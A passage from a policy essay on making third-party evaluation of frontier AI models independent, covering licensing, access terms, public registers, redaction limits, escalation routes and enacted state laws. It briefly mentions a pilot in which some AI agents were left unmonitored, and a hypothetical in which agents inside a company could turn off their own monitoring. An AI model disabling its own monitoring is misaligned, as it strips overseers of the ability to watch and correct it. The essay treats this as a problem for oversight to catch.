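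A licence doesn't remove the conflict of interest if developers can choose among the licensed evaluators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a competitive market in which companies opt in to verification, but a company could then look for the most lenient licence holder. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. Insurance might work well for ordinary harms, but Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, which makes them difficult to insure. An insurer also can't pay out more than it has. Assigning evaluators to developers would answer the objection more directly.

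Whoever grants licences or assigns work could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports compulsory government review of new models, warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market.

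Choosing evaluators by lot gives some protection, because an official who has to draw a name at random can't hand the work to a friend. The official could still keep critics off the eligible list, so the licensing body should publish its criteria and its reasons for each refusal, and allow appeals. The licensing body needn't be part of the government. ABET, a nonprofit, accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and a formal appeals process.

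Kalkar and colleagues also think the body that licenses evaluators shouldn't conduct evaluations itself. The federal discussion draft from June would have CAISI do both, which could make CAISI reluctant to license an organisation that had contradicted its results.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair.

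### Access terms set before the work begins

An evaluator that has to request access during testing has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose that it instead write down, before testing begins, the question, the model version, its methods and the evidence it needs. The licensing body would check that these requests were proportionate. A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make a final and binding decision.

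The evaluator could still ask for more after an unexpected result, but it would record the request and the reason. Its report would separate planned tests from later exploration, so readers could tell whether the evaluator had changed its question after seeing the results.

Some information will still be missing, because it doesn't exist or the developer won't release it. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. They describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. The agency couldn't give the state auditor complete, credible and timely data, which delayed later audits. An auditor in that position should be able to report what it couldn't assess and why, without implying that the system passed.

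A developer might be content with a finding of "insufficient evidence" if it could release the model anyway, so the finding needs a consequence. A government evaluator could respond by running its own full test, and a regulator with the necessary powers could delay the release until the developer supplied the evidence.

Arbitration also takes time, and leading developers release a new model about every two months, so an arbitrator might need to decide within days, with the evaluator reporting the gap in the meantime. Evaluators with guaranteed access could also leak secrets, so Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body check their security and withdraw the licence of any that mishandle confidential material.

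Evaluators need some protection too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer promise by contract not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

### A public register and narrower redactions

A public register would stop a developer from hiding an unfavourable report by keeping the evaluation secret. Before testing began, the developer would register each outside evaluation, stating who would carry it out, what question it would address, who was paying and when the report was due. It would later add a link to the report or explain why there wasn't one. Fathom draws an analogy with clinical trial registries, which help researchers compare and build on trials.

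In the earlier example of 1,000 models, if a registered evaluation never led to a report, an official could infer that the model had a 67% chance of being dangerous, instead of 25%.

Running a register would cost little, but an early public entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. To avoid this, the developer could file a dated entry with the government and publish it when the model is released. Developers might also commission fewer evaluations if they had to register them all, but a law could require a minimum number. Even without a law, a government evaluator could refuse to rely on any outside evaluation that the developer hadn't registered before testing began.

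Narrowing the developer's right to redact would protect the contents of the report. Dario Amodei has proposed that Anthropic be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues favour a similar limit, with a deadline for redaction requests and a statement from the evaluator about whether any cuts affect its conclusions. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover nearly everything about an unreleased model. An independent panel of evaluators could settle disputes over redactions. Kalkar and colleagues propose such a panel for technical disagreements about findings.

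Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but would have to tell the public the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. The serious drawback is that the public would lose the findings it most needed, although the register would at least show how often each developer used the clause.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that when the developer has to correct something, the full, confidential report should go to the relevant regulator or court as well as the licensing body. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator assessed, the overall result and its limits. Developers may worry that a court could later force the government to disclose the full report. Legislators could reduce that risk with an exemption like the one in Illinois.

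### Where an evaluator can take a serious problem

A report published after three months is little use if an evaluator finds a danger today. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for getting an urgent finding to someone who can act on it:

| Who hears about an unresolved problem | Advantage | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody beyond the evaluator's usual contacts | The developer has no new procedures to set up | Senior managers may never learn of it |
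| A senior employee responsible for safety | One named person has to answer for the response | That person may play down bad news or lack the power to act |
| The board or another oversight body | It can overrule managers | It may lack independence or the authority to compel action |
| A government body | It may be able to investigate and order changes | Developers face more legal and reputational risk, and may refuse to host evaluators |

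In its 2026 pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The pilot seems to have had no formal procedure for getting problems fixed. The informal approach worked because Anthropic wanted to fix the bug, and METR's report describes no procedure for a case in which Anthropic declined.

Charnock and colleagues would use the options in sequence, starting with the senior employee and going to the government only in exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The government would receive a largely unredacted report written for the purpose. The contract should name the government body in advance and define what would justify contacting it, but Charnock and colleagues don't specify the thresholds.

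An evaluator's contract with a company could set fixed deadlines for reporting problems. If the evaluator found that AI agents inside the company could turn off their own monitoring, the contract might require it to tell the head of safety that day, the board if the agents were still running unmonitored a week later, and the government if the board did nothing. The evaluator would then not have to decide, under pressure, whether a problem was serious enough to justify angering the company.

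Developers that host evaluators voluntarily could refuse these terms, and Charnock and colleagues accept that, until assessments are compulsory, it may be hard to set up a way for evaluators to escalate concerns to government. In the meantime, contracts can preserve individual evaluators' right to blow the whistle and protect them from retaliation by the developer or their own employer.

### How a scheme can fail

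Even a well-funded and independent evaluator can study the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

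*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* raises a related problem with New York State's frontier AI law. A developer can satisfy the law with either a rigorous evaluator or a consultant who merely completes a checklist. The law also penalises developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so, as in Illinois, they have a reason to promise little. Pooled payment and random assignment wouldn't fix either problem, because the fund would still pay for whatever evaluations the law required.

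Kalkar and colleagues think current American proposals concentrate too much on catastrophic risks from the models themselves. The same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and only the screening may need an outside evaluation. A government evaluator can reasonably focus on weapons, but it shouldn't present a favourable biology evaluation as evidence that the model treats job applicants fairly.

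A scheme is most likely to protect companies and leave the public worse off when a favourable evaluation gives the developer a legal benefit, such as support in a lawsuit. Legislators could limit the benefit to harms the evaluator tested for, and withdraw it if the developer changed the model or withheld evidence.

### Commissioning evaluators directly

A government could avoid the need for many of these arrangements by hiring evaluators itself. The evaluators would then have a duty to the government, and the developer would have no say over their pay or their next contract. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a limited audit at $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, 30 evaluations a year would cost $9 million to $18 million.

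The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, tried a version of this with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, the arrangement let the government create benchmarks while independent organisations did the technical testing. But testing before release remained voluntary, and a government contract can't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or the law requires it.

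Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require an expert review of a firm and choose the reviewer, while the firm pays. This useful compromise spares taxpayers the cost without letting the firm pick a lenient reviewer, although the authority sometimes lets the firm make the appointment.

Governments can also build their own expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff and stay independent of commercial interests. Setting it up would take longer than hiring METR or SecureBio, but officials would be less dependent on a handful of outside groups.

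Secrecy and politics are the main dangers of putting a government in charge. The Cato Institute (2026) criticises the White House's framework for AI because, according to a report it cites, the government won't disclose which companies are covered, what criteria it uses or who its trusted partners are. A government might also treat a national champion leniently or a company it dislikes harshly. A government could address some of these concerns by publishing its contracts, methods and main results, and by letting evaluators publish too.

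Direct commissioning makes most sense for the few dangers that could kill many people. A government should be running its own tests for these anyway, and it may hold secret information that evaluators need. A compulsory common fund suits the much larger amount of routine testing, which few governments have the staff to manage contract by contract.

### What the enacted laws already contain

Illinois, California and Connecticut have adopted parts of these remedies, mostly the ones that cost developers least:

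| Remedy | Closest provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Illinois and California's SB 813 ban payment that depends on the result | Developers can still pay their evaluators directly |
| Assignment and rotation | None | Developers choose, and can keep the same evaluator |
| Licensing | SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot approve verification organisations | Developers don't have to use them |
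| Cooling-off period | California's AB 1405 bars auditors from job talks during an audit | They can apply as soon as it ends |
| Access rights | Illinois auditors get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit | An arbitrator for disputes |
| "Insufficient evidence" | AB 1405 requires auditors to describe gaps in their evidence | The auditor sends the report only to the company |
| Public register | AB 1405 registers auditors | It doesn't list evaluations |
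| Narrow redaction right | Illinois limits the grounds and requires reasons | The developer makes the cuts itself |
| Full report to government | Illinois sends officials a redacted copy | Officials have no automatic right to the rest |

Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether verification organisations would be useful, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to find their own evaluators.

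California's rules for designating verification organisations aren't due until 2028, so they could still add some of the missing safeguards. They could require the organisations to keep a public list of the evaluations they start, or to wait before taking other work from a company they have assessed.
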